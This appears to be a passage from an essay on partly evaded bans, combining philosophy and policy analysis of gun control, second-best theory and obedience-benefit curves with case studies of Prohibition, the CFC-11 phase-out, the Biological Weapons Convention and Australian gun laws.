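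This works only if the exchange happens. If Abby gives up her shotgun and the rifle never arrives, her chance of survival falls from 25% to 5%. Peaceful gun owners could be left similarly worse off if they comply with a ban and others don't. Crummett and Swenson avoid the problem by supposing that the ban prevents more violent crime than it causes. Their argument can lower Huemer's requirement from benefits many times greater than the harm to benefits somewhat greater than the harm, but only if people would be safer according to a forecast that accounts for evasion.

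Crummett and Swenson also suggest that losing a gun may make its owner safer by reducing the risk of suicide. In one study they cite, nearly half of the people who survived a suicide attempt said they had thought about it for less than ten minutes. Huemer objects that a liberal state shouldn't restrict guns to protect people from themselves, and they reply that many suicides aren't carefully considered choices. If Crummett and Swenson are right, some owners would gain from giving up their guns even if robbers kept theirs.

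The government sometimes does know who would be in more danger. Crummett and Swenson accept a proposal by David DeGrazia to let people own handguns if they can show a special need for protection and pass a demanding safety course. The woman with the violent ex-husband could apply. A ban with this exemption would be easier to defend against Huemer, although some people in danger wouldn't be able to prove it.

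### What those who obey must bear

Evasion can also make a ban unfair to the people who obey it. Liam Murphy argued that nobody has to give more because others give less. His principle was about helping people in need, but it can be extended to the burdens a law imposes.

Suppose a pesticide ban would cost each farmer only $1,000 a year if everyone obeyed, because crop prices would rise and cover most of their losses. If half of the farmers keep spraying, prices stay low and each farmer who obeys loses $3,000. On this extension of Murphy's principle, the state may ask a farmer who obeys to bear $1,000 of that loss but not the other $2,000.

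Critics reply that people often have to do more than their share, as when nine of ten adults walk away from a pond where ten children are drowning. The adult who stays can fairly complain about the nine who left, but not about the children, who did nothing wrong.

The farm workers did nothing wrong either, so the honest farmers should direct their complaint at the farmers who cheat and at a government that fails to stop them. But the honest farmer's extra burden differs somewhat from that of the adult at the pond, whose extra work saves more children. The honest farmer stops spraying, just as she would have if everyone had obeyed, and her additional $2,000 loss gives nobody more protection. That loss is justified, if at all, because the legislature can't get the ban's protection without imposing the loss.

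Other philosophers doubt that people must always do even their fair share. Laura Valentini argues that the duty lapses when other people's disobedience makes fulfilling it predictably pointless. Tamar Schapiro worries instead that obeying may turn a person into a tool of those who don't. A shopkeeper has reason to feel used if handing in his gun makes it easier for a robber to threaten him. If the legislature forces him to hand it in, it can't defend itself by saying that he agreed to the risk.

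The expected effect still matters, because nobody can calculate the extra $2,000 without predicting how many farmers will cheat. But one law can be fairer than another with the same total effect. Suppose two bans would each prevent 400 poisonings and cost farmers $200,000 in all. One costs 200 farmers $1,000 each, while the other costs 100 honest farmers $2,000 each because the rest evade it. The legislature has a reason to prefer the first. If only the second is available, its unfairness is a weak reason to reject it and let 400 workers be poisoned, but a strong reason to compensate the 100 farmers, preferably with fines collected from those who kept spraying.

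## How benefits change when only some obey

Estimating a law's expected effect requires knowing how its benefit changes with the number of people who obey it. The benefit may be roughly proportional to obedience. The invented pesticide ban would have prevented 1,000 poisonings a year if every farmer obeyed, and the advisers expected it to prevent 400 if about half did. But the benefit can also fall much faster than obedience. If half the villagers sleep through guard duty, all four gates are safe on only one night in sixteen. Among Kuznicki's pacifists, 99% obedience was even worse than a much lower rate.

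### When one condition of the best outcome fails

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theorem of the second best. Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions, and one of them fails. The best outcome still available may not meet the other conditions, even if people could meet them. So meeting more of the conditions can make things better or worse.

In *Assessing Ideal Theories* (2015), the political theorist David Wiens describes an economy with three goods. Apples cost $3 a pound to produce and bananas cost $1, and both sell at cost. Coconuts cost $1.50 each to produce, but a monopoly sells them for $3. In an efficient economy, each price would equal the cost of producing one more unit. The monopoly breaks this condition for coconuts, so people buy too few of them.

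Whether the government should make sure that apples sell at cost depends on how shoppers respond to a higher price. Suppose it puts a 10-cent tax on apples. A shopper who only just preferred apples to coconuts now buys a coconut. She loses at most 10 cents' worth of enjoyment, and the economy saves $1.50 in resources. Other shoppers switch to bananas and also lose at most 10 cents' worth. (People who still buy apples pay the tax, but that money goes to the government and isn't lost.) If enough people switch to coconuts, the tax does good, even though it breaks a condition that previously held. But if people mostly eat apples and coconuts together in fruit salad, the tax reduces coconut sales even further and does harm.

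*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises Lipsey and Lancaster's example about tariffs. A small country makes one good and imports two others, and it can't change the duty on one of the imports. A fully efficient economy would have no duties, but here the best duty on the other import isn't zero. It may be higher or lower than the fixed duty, or negative (a subsidy), depending on which goods people use together and which they substitute for one another.

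None of this shows that partial measures are generally bad. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey calls the theorem a "purely negative, proscriptive result". It rules out using the conditions of the best outcome as a guide to single reforms, but it doesn't imply that policymakers should do nothing until they can fix everything. Lipsey agrees with one of his critics, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, that governments should tax heavy polluters even if they don't know how the tax will interact with every other market. Similarly, the theorem gives no reason to presume either that a half-obeyed law does good or that it does harm.

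The theorem also has an exception, which economists call separability. If two parts of an economy don't affect each other, a failure in one is no reason to depart from efficiency in the other. Lipsey accepts this but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in real economies. Single laws may offer better examples. A farmer who obeys a ban on spraying protects his own workers even if other farms keep spraying.

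### From prices to political ideals

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, illustrated the theorem with a car buyer who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce, which the dealer doesn't have. A new silver Ford has two of the three features he wanted, yet he may prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which has none of them. Other philosophers pointed out that colour and age are superficial, unlike freedom or equality. Many of them concluded that the theorem matters when people choose institutions and policies, but not when they choose the principles behind them.

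*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) argues that the theory also applies to principles people reach by weighing values against one another, because its proof covers any problem of maximising something. If a society can't achieve the ideal balance between freedom and security, aiming at the ideal balance between freedom and equality may be a mistake.

Wiens's illustration has a flaw, though. He gives freedom, equality and security scores *f*, *e* and *s* between 0 and 1, and takes a society's value to be *f* × *e* × *s*. The three trade off against each other, so that *f* + *e*²*s*² = 1. The ideal balance between freedom and security is then *f*/*s* = 2*se*², and the ideal balance between freedom and equality is *f*/*e* = 2*es*². Wiens supposes that something prevents the first balance, and finds that the best remaining society misses the second too,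 although he says a society could still achieve it. But both equations reduce to *f* = 2*e*²*s*², so a society that misses one balance must miss the other. The example therefore can't show that keeping the second balance would be a mistake, because keeping it is impossible. His general claim still stands, since it relies on Lipsey and Lancaster's proof, not this example.

Wiens also thinks that political theorists apply the theorem too freely. If circumstances only make one value harder to achieve, he argues, people should settle for less of it, as they would expect. In his earlier paper, he argues that the theorem applies when a condition of the ideal itself goes unmet, and that an assumption behind the ideal can be false without this happening. For example, a farmer who illegally keeps a drum of pesticide in his barn and never opens it has broken the ban, but his workers are as safe as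 if he had obeyed.

In reply to Wiens, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best achievable state may always be the one closest to the ideal, if we describe states by features that are valuable in themselves and if having more of each is always better. Even if he is right, more obedience to a pesticide ban isn't necessarily better, because obeying the ban is valuable mainly for what it prevents. A country where 60% of farmers obey may have more poisonings than one where 20% do, even though it is closer to full obedience.

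### Proportional, threshold and reversal curves

Suppose a law has a benefit of 100, before enforcement costs, if everyone obeys it. Let *a* be the share of people who obey. The benefit can vary with *a* in many ways, but three are especially useful to distinguish.

On a *proportional* curve, the benefit is 100*a*, so 50% obedience brings 50% of the benefit. This happens when each person's obedience does the same amount of good whatever the others do. The pesticide ban would fit this curve if all the farms were alike and the farmers who broke the ban sprayed no more than before. If the farms differ, partial obedience can bring more than a proportional share of the benefit. Suppose ten of 100 farms employ 60% of the workers, and inspectors visit those ten first. If only those ten obey, 10% obedience brings 60% of the benefit.

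On a *threshold* curve, the law does nothing until nearly everyone obeys, because a few people can undo what all the others have done. If an island bans boats from carrying animals to keep out rats that would eat its seabirds' eggs, one careless captain may be enough to defeat the ban. Adding gates to the village example produces such a curve. With four gates, the village was safe on about two nights in three at 90% acceptance. With 40 gates, the chance that every guard is awake would be *a*⁴⁰, so the village would be safe on only about one night in 68 at 90% acceptance. It would need 99% acceptance to be safe on two nights in three.

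On a *reversal* curve, partial obedience is worse than having no law. One cause is selective compliance, when the least dangerous people obey and their obedience itself does some harm. Suppose again that peaceful owners' guns prevent 25 killings a year in the invented town with 10,000 gun owners. If all 9,000 peaceful owners obey a ban and none of the 1,000 criminals do, the ban prevents the ten killings that peaceful owners would have committed but allows 25 others, so 90% obedience results in 15 more deaths. If the criminals obeyed too, the ban would prevent all 100 shootings and save at least 75 lives on balance.

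The other main cause is displacement, in which a ban moves an activity to another place, supplier or form instead of ending it. Displacement reduces a ban's benefit, but it makes the ban harmful only if the displaced activity is worse than the original. Suppose a fraction *a* of people obey and the rest move to a version that does *k* times as much harm. If the original harm was 100, the ban's benefit is 100 − 100*k*(1 − *a*), which is positive only when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*.

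| Harm of the displaced version, compared with the original | Obedience needed before the ban does any good |
| --- | --- |
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 90% |

The invented carpet workshops fit the second row, because the risk of injury in hidden workshops was twice as high. The formula assumes that everyone who disobeys goes into hiding, which may be wrong when hardly anyone obeys. For example, buyers don't need smugglers if shops still sell a banned pesticide openly. A ban that almost everyone ignores may therefore do less harm than one that half of people obey.

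### The same law on each curve

Suppose enforcing the law costs 20 no matter how many people obey. The legislature thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will obey, a 50% chance that half will, and a 30% chance that only a tenth will.

| Share who obey | Probability | Proportional | Threshold at 90% | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −40 |
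| A tenth | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Average benefit | | 48 | 20 | −3 |
| Expected effect, after enforcement costs | | 28 | 0 | −23 |

The ideal effect is 100 − 20 = 80 in all three cases, so someone who knew only that figure couldn't tell whether the law was worth having.

A forecast of average obedience isn't enough either, because on the threshold curve a legislature also needs to know how likely it is that everyone obeys. Average obedience here is 48%. On the proportional curve, 48% obedience is worth 48, which is also the average benefit. On the threshold curve, it is worth nothing, so a legislature that planned for the average would expect to lose the 20 it spent on enforcement. But it breaks even on average, because there is a one in five chance that everyone obeys.

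How likely full obedience must be for the law to be worth enacting depends on the curve. Suppose the chance of full obedience varies, while obedience by half the people stays five-thirds as likely as obedience by a tenth. On the proportional curve, the law is worth enacting even if full obedience is impossible. On the threshold curve, the chance of full obedience must be above 20%, and on the reversal curve it must be above about 38%.

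Better obedience can lower a policy's expected effect. Suppose the legislature could rule out the worst case, so that at least half the people were sure to obey and the chance of half obedience rose to 80%. The expected effect would rise from 28 to 40 on the proportional curve, stay at 0 on the threshold curve, and fall from −23 to −32 on the reversal curve.

A legislator may not know which curve applies. If she thinks all three are equally likely, the law's expected effect is (28 + 0 − 23)/3, or about 1.7, which is barely a reason to vote for it. But if she could find out before voting which curve was right, she would vote for the law only if the proportional curve was right, and her expected gain would be 28/3, or about 9.3. Finding out would therefore be worth 28/3 − 5/3, or about 7.7.

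### What an advocate has to supply

Wiens argues that people who want to pursue an ideal must either offer evidence that it is likely enough to come about, or compare the probable results of trying to get close to it with those of the alternatives. Offering that evidence requires studying what keeps things as they are and whether any available step would change it. For the comparison, he notes, they should strictly estimate a range of results with their probabilities. Once someone has made this comparison, he thinks, the ideal adds no reason for choosing one option over another.

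An advocate of the pesticide ban therefore has to show more than that it would prevent 1,000 poisonings if every farmer obeyed. She has to estimate how likely various rates of obedience are, and how many workers the obedient farmers employ at each rate. She also has to estimate what the other farmers would spray, and how poisonous it is compared with what they use now. If obeying exposes people to a new danger, as giving up a gun might, she has to estimate that too. And she needs to know whether a few offenders could undo everyone else's efforts, because then 80% obedience might do no more good than 10%. These estimates can be rough. If smuggled pesticide is twice as poisonous as the legal kind and every farmer who disobeys will use it, she needs to show only that obedience will be far enough above half to justify the cost of enforcement.

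Ng argued that a policymaker who can't tell which way to depart from an efficiency rule should keep to the rule. Lipsey replied that hardly any real market follows such rules, and that someone who can't tell which changes would be improvements should leave things as they are. For example, suppose that welfare is highest at some unknown level of a tax and falls more and more steeply on either side. A small change in the right direction might gain 4, while an equal change in the wrong direction loses 6. If both are equally likely, the change loses 1 on average.

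Lipsey's argument applies only when changes are small and policymakers know almost nothing, and a legislature considering a ban usually knows something about who will obey. But an advocate who can't say anything about partial obedience still has to justify the cost of enforcement, which is 20 for every curve in the example.

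## What happened under past bans that were partly evaded

Past bans give some evidence about how many people obey, what the others do instead, and how much of the benefit remains. The evidence is usually imperfect, because people who break a law don't report it and nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. But the records are good enough to debate the effects of four bans: Prohibition in the United States, the phase-out of an ozone-destroying gas, the treaty against biological weapons, and Australia's gun restrictions.

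### Alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect in January 1920 and banned the making, selling and transporting of alcoholic drinks. Its supporters blamed drink for poverty, crime, domestic violence and early death, and expected the ban to greatly reduce all four. The evangelist Billy Sunday predicted that the country would turn its prisons into factories.

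Prohibition didn't forbid drinking. People could legally finish what they had stored before 1920, get whiskey on a doctor's prescription and, in practice, ferment fruit juice at home. Because some of the alcohol Americans drank in the 1920s was legal, total consumption overstates how much they evaded the ban.

Nobody kept accounts of illegal sales, so economists have to infer drinking from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, by Miron and Zwiebel, uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then climbed to 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption barely changed immediately after repeal in 1933, and returned to roughly its old level over the following decade.

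If these estimates are right, Americans in the later years of Prohibition were drinking about a third less than before it. But it is hard to tell how much of the drop the ban caused. If the ban had still been preventing a third of all drinking in 1932, consumption should have jumped after repeal, but it didn't. Perhaps the ban was having little effect by then, or perhaps the Depression and new habits kept people from drinking more once they legally could.

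Miron (1999) later reached a lower estimate in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluding that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He offers three possible explanations. Drinkers may not have cared much about price, although many earlier studies found that they did. Forbidding alcohol may have made it more attractive. Or prices may not have risen much, because bootleggers could dodge taxes and regulations cheaply. He finds some support in the data for the last explanation.

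Much of the disagreement comes from the indicators used to measure drinking. Arrests for drunkenness depend on what the police choose to do. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, are harder to manipulate. But they fall soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, and can take years or decades to rise after people start. So cirrhosis deaths could have made the ban look more successful in the late 1920s than it was.

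Dills and Miron, in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates across states and concluded that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%, while state dry laws had a minimal effect. Cirrhosis deaths were already falling before 1920, so simply comparing the 1920s with the years before would overstate Prohibition's effect.

These gains must be weighed against the harms of the illegal trade. Bootleggers sold industrial alcohol, which the government required manufacturers to poison so that nobody would drink it. In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) estimated the harm by studying what happened after repeal. Cities allowed alcohol again at different times after 1933, and repeal in a city was associated with an 11.6% fall in deaths from accidents not involving cars. Jacks and colleagues attribute the fall to safer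 alcohol because this category includes accidental poisonings. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the category also includes falls and drownings. In a separate paper, they found that repeal slightly increased infant deaths.

Prohibition's effect on murder is the most contested part of its record. The national homicide rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 people in 1920 to nearly 10 in 1933 and then fell. Gang wars are an obvious explanation, since people in an illegal trade can't take their disputes to court, but part of the rise may have come from adding more states to the national death statistics, some of which had high murder rates. The economist Emily Owens compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found no overall increase in murder after accounting for changes in population.

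Prohibition could have reduced drinking and still increased the total harm from it. If Americans drank 65% as much as before, total harm would have fallen only if the average drink did less than about 1.5 times as much harm as before (1 ÷ 0.65). Nobody has a reliable figure for how the harm per drink changed. The ban probably saved some heavy drinkers from liver disease and probably led to other people being poisoned, and it achieved much less than its supporters had promised.

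### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, insulating foam and many other products. These gases destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1987, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that came to require CFC production to end worldwide by 2010. If everyone complied, the ozone layer would gradually recover.

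Even full compliance wouldn't have stopped CFC emissions in 2010, because old foam and equipment hold a large stock of CFCs, called the "bank", that leaks for decades. So the sign of compliance would be a decline in emissions as the bank ran down. Governments reported almost no production of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, after 2006.

Measurements of the air didn't match those reports. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) analysed measurements from remote stations around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 0.85% a year between 2002 and 2012. The decline should then have sped up, but by 2015–2017 it had slowed to about 0.4% a year. From this they calculated that annual emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes to 67,000.

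The decline could also have slowed because the atmosphere was destroying less of the gas, but two other measurements suggested new emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more. And at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial chemicals blown over from eastern Asia, which it hadn't done before 2012.

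Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent sources. For the bank to explain the emissions, the fraction leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolished buildings would release some CFC-11, but this should have shown up first in rich countries, and US emissions were falling. Factories making other chemicals might produce a little by accident. None of these seemed large enough, so the likeliest explanation was new production that nobody had reported. (Changes in air circulation could still have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase.)

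Researchers then looked for the factories. Matt Rigby and colleagues reported in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) that emissions from eastern mainland China had risen by about 7 gigagrams a year, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over. They then used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

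Evidence on the ground supported this. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make foam. China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings at the time but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties.

Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs many of the stations, gives these estimates in gigagrams a year:

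| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Each global figure is uncertain by about 10 gigagrams. The changes are more certain than the levels, and the fall in eastern China accounts for roughly 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Emissions of the chemicals that factories use or produce when making CFC-11 followed the same pattern, which strengthens the case that illegal production had started and then declined. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a continuing decline in emissions of a related gas.

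The lasting damage appears small. The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023) reports that the illegal emissions probably delayed recovery by about a year. Montzka and others had feared a delay of up to a decade if the emissions continued. CFC-11 emissions had peaked at about 350 gigagrams a year in the late 1980s and fallen by nearly 300 gigagrams a year before the cheating began, so an extra 13 gigagrams a year reversed only about 4% of the fall.

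Emissions understate how much the factories made, though, because most of the gas may still be inside the foam. NOAA estimates that illegal production added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the global bank, a range so wide that the eventual harm is hard to predict. Montzka told The Boston Globe that a large addition to the bank would delay recovery by a few more years. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that scientists have located the source of at least half of the unexpected emissions, but that gaps in monitoring are too large for them to tell whether all of the emissions have ended.

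A legal exemption may have done more damage than this evasion. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6% in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026), and found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Better enforcement wouldn't prevent this, since every factory involved could be obeying the treaty, so the treaty's ideal effect was smaller than its designers thought.

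How much good the protocol has done depends on what would have happened without it. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and WMO estimates that the protocol will have avoided 0.5–1°C of global warming by mid-century. But WMO calls this comparison extreme, because it assumes that uncontrolled emissions would have grown by 3–3.5% a year. Some companies might have switched to other chemicals anyway. Even so, it is hard to find a reasonable baseline under which a few years of illegal foam-making would cancel the benefit.

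### Biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. If every state obeyed, no army could start an epidemic on purpose, and nobody would die in accidents at biological weapons laboratories.

The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Britain acknowledged when it proposed a treaty in 1968 that nobody could verify a ban on germ weapons in the usual way, but it argued for one anyway.

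President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and the US military had destroyed its stocks by 1973. His advisers thought the weapons were unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, but that poorer states might find them a cheap way to threaten the United States. On that reasoning, the United States could gain from disarming even if some other states didn't, so the case for the ban didn't depend entirely on every state complying.

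The Soviet Union signed and ratified the convention but violated it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s, its leaders created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that used work on medicines and vaccines as cover. Biopreparat and military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reconstruct the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), partly from interviews with people who worked in it.

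Outsiders got their best early clue from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were able to investigate in the 1990s, they mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat wouldn't explain.

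The United States accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk in 1980 but couldn't prove it. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, almost twenty years after it began to expand. The US government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

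As far as anyone knows, the great majority of the Biological Weapons Convention's members had no germ weapons. A few cheated, including South Africa and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest in history. This looks like a very bad case of selective compliance, which simply counting the states that complied would obscure.

It is less obvious what the disarmed states lost. The Soviet Union isn't known to have used germ weapons against any of them. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation, and its own anthrax wouldn't have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. Vaccines might have, and the convention allows defensive research. Huemer's worry about disarming peaceful gun owners has less force here, because germ weapons added little protection for states with nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies.

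Western governments may also have believed the treaty had removed the danger and spent less on preparing for it. They learned the size of the Soviet programme only from defectors. But they might have known just as little without a treaty, since the secrecy didn't depend on one.

It is also unclear whether the ban made the Soviet programme larger. Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to get ahead while their rivals disarmed, but they also had reasons to expand unrelated to the treaty, including advances in genetics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, has said he believed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after visiting their old facilities in 1991. If many of his colleagues thought the same, inspections might have reassured Soviet officials as well as exposing their programme.

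The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. If the Soviet programme had carried a 1% chance each year of starting a terrible epidemic, the chance of twenty years without one would still have been 82%. Estimating the convention's expected effect means including that risk and comparing it with the risk if several great powers had kept such programmes openly.

### Gun laws in Australia and the United States

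In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments quickly agreed to ban most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and of pump-action shotguns. They also agreed to register all guns and to require owners to have a licence and a good reason, other than self-defence, for owning a gun. Supporters mainly hoped to prevent another massacre, and some expected fewer murders and suicides.

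After Australia banned certain guns in 1996, the government paid owners for them, and they handed in about 650,000, roughly a fifth of all the guns in the country. Nobody knows how many banned guns owners kept, because several states hadn't required people to register rifles and shotguns. Australia's criminal intelligence agency later gave 260,000 as a conservative estimate of the number of illegal guns, and another amnesty in 2017 brought in about 57,000 guns. Those totals include guns that people had smuggled, stolen or merely failed to register, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the guns banned in 1996 owners kept.

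Researchers agree that gun deaths fell afterwards but disagree about how much of the fall the law caused, because gun deaths were already falling. In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill (2010) tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing states where owners handed in many guns per person with states where they handed in few. They concluded that the buyback reduced gun suicides by almost 80% and didn't significantly change deaths by other methods. The estimate for gun murders was similar but much less precise.

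An 80% reduction seems large for removing a fifth of the guns. Part of the explanation may be that the number of households with a gun reportedly fell by nearly half, and a household's first gun affects suicide risk more than its fourth. But Australia has only eight states and territories, so one unusual state could change the result considerably.

Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones were more cautious in *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia* (2016). They found that gun deaths fell faster after 1996 than before. But suicides and murders without guns also fell, by even more, which is hard to attribute to a gun law. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the law had caused the change.

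The law was designed to prevent mass shootings, but they are too rare to show with much confidence whether it worked. Chapman and his colleagues counted 13 shootings in Australia with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to Port Arthur, and none in the following 20 years. New Zealand, which didn't adopt a similar ban, also went about two decades without such a shooting, until a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019. In December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police said one of the attackers had a licence and legally owned his guns, so the failure was in what the law permitted, much like the treaty exemption for chemical ingredients.

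The most thorough review of American research is *The Science of Gun Policy*, by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND excludes studies that can't separate a law's effect from other changes, and gives its highest rating only where several of the remaining studies agree. The few findings that earned this rating in the fourth edition (2024) include evidence that laws requiring owners to store guns away from children reduce gun deaths among young people. Laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun, or to use deadly force instead of retreating, appear to increase gun murders. RAND found the evidence on whether assault weapon bans affect mass shootings inconclusive.

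Police can rarely check how people keep guns at home, and many owners presumably ignore gun storage laws, but the laws seem to save lives anyway. The benefit doesn't depend on nearly everyone obeying, because each child who can't reach a gun is safer whatever the neighbours do.

This evidence does not settle the philosophers' dispute over banning private guns in the United States. No American state has tried such a ban, and Australia, which had far fewer guns, banned only some types. The evidence on suicide counts against the idea that disarming peaceful owners saves hardly anyone. It is much less informative about whether armed householders deter attackers, which Huemer's prediction of net harm depends on.

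### Comparing the four bans

| Ban | How the benefit seems to vary with obedience | How visible the evasion was | Who evaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol | Roughly proportional, minus harms from the illegal trade | Obvious, but hard to measure | Ordinary drinkers and their suppliers |
| CFC-11 | Proportional | Measurable in the air within about five years | Probably small factories |
| Biological weapons | Close to a threshold for the risk of a deliberate epidemic | Hidden for almost twenty years | A superpower and a few other states |
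| Guns in Australia | Perhaps proportional for suicide, unclear for murder | Unregistered guns remain uncounted | Owners who kept banned guns, and criminals |

The curves in the second column are judgements, since none of these records covers the same ban at many levels of obedience. The clearest case is CFC-11, where a little cheating does a little harm because a tonne of the gas does about the same damage whoever releases it. With smallpox, one government's stock could be enough to start an epidemic, so 99% obedience might leave much of the original danger. The smallpox curve is a reversal curve only if the obedient states had been using their own germ weapons to deter the others. Only Prohibition has left much evidence that evasion created new harms, and the size of those harms is uncertain.

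Detecting evasion helped enforce the ban on CFC-11 but not Prohibition. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could detect emissions from a factory that no inspector had visited. Knowing roughly where the gas came from allowed the Chinese government to act against a limited number of businesses. It was also widely known in the 1920s that Americans were drinking, but this did little to stop them, because Prohibition agents would have had to act against millions of customers. Biological weapons work is harder to detect, because a laboratory growing anthrax can look like one making vaccines.

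The cases also differ in a third way, which is how dangerous the evaders were. The foam-makers' CFC-11 was no more harmful than anyone else's, whereas the Soviet Union was the state its rivals most wanted to disarm. Drinkers may fall between the two. By the estimates above, cirrhosis fell by 10–20% while drinking fell by a third or more for much of Prohibition. Light drinkers may have given up alcohol more readily than heavy drinkers, who are the ones who get cirrhosis. The delay before cirrhosis appears, or an error in the estimates of drinking, could also explain the gap.

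Four cases can't show which of these differences matters most, because the bans differ in too many ways at once. The CFC-11 ban had good monitoring, but it also had a proportional curve, few producers and affordable substitutes, and any of these might explain why it did well. We also can't infer how often partly evaded bans work from the number of successes here, because these four cases are famous and well documented, and governments choose what to ban partly by what they think people will give up.

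Undetected cheating biases the record too. If the Soviet Union had avoided the leak at Sverdlovsk and kept its scientists from defecting, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look almost perfectly obeyed. A list of partly evaded bans leaves out any whose evasion nobody has noticed yet, and those may include some of the worst failures.

The Montreal Protocol alone shows that a ban can do great good even if some people evade it, so the prediction that a law will be broken isn't by itself a sufficient objection. One clear case of net harm would refute the opposite claim, that a ban which would do good under full compliance will also do good in practice. Prohibition is the best candidate here, but disagreements about its effects on drinking, poisoning and murder leave the net harm unproven.

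## Whether expected obedience is fixed or can be changed

Obedience to a ban can change a lot after the ban begins. Drinking fell sharply at the start of Prohibition and then seems to have partly recovered, while emissions of CFC-11 from eastern China dropped soon after scientists reported violations of the ban on it. Yet critics of a proposed ban often predict a level of evasion and treat it as fixed. Supporters reply that the level depends partly on what the legislature enacts, what it spends on enforcement and whether people expect their neighbours to obey.

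If the supporters are right, a forecast that half the farmers will obey is incomplete without the number of inspectors. Supporters still have to show that some affordable version of the law would work, so they can't just assume perfect obedience. But a critic who has shown that people would evade one version hasn't ruled out the others.

### What deterrence costs

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* set out the standard model of deterrence, in which people break a law when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by obeying it. A farmer who cares only about his average gains and losses will use a banned pesticide when his profit from it is greater than *p* × *f*, where *p* is his chance of being caught and *f* is the fine.

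Suppose there are 10,000 farms, whose yearly profits from spraying are spread evenly between $0 and $4,000. The fine is $30,000, and each inspection costs $500 and always detects spraying.

| Farms inspected per year | Expected fine for spraying | Share who obey | Cost of inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | $600 | 15% | $100,000 |
| 500 | $1,500 | 38% | $250,000 |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | 75% | $500,000 |
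| 1,333 | $4,000 | 100% | $667,000 |

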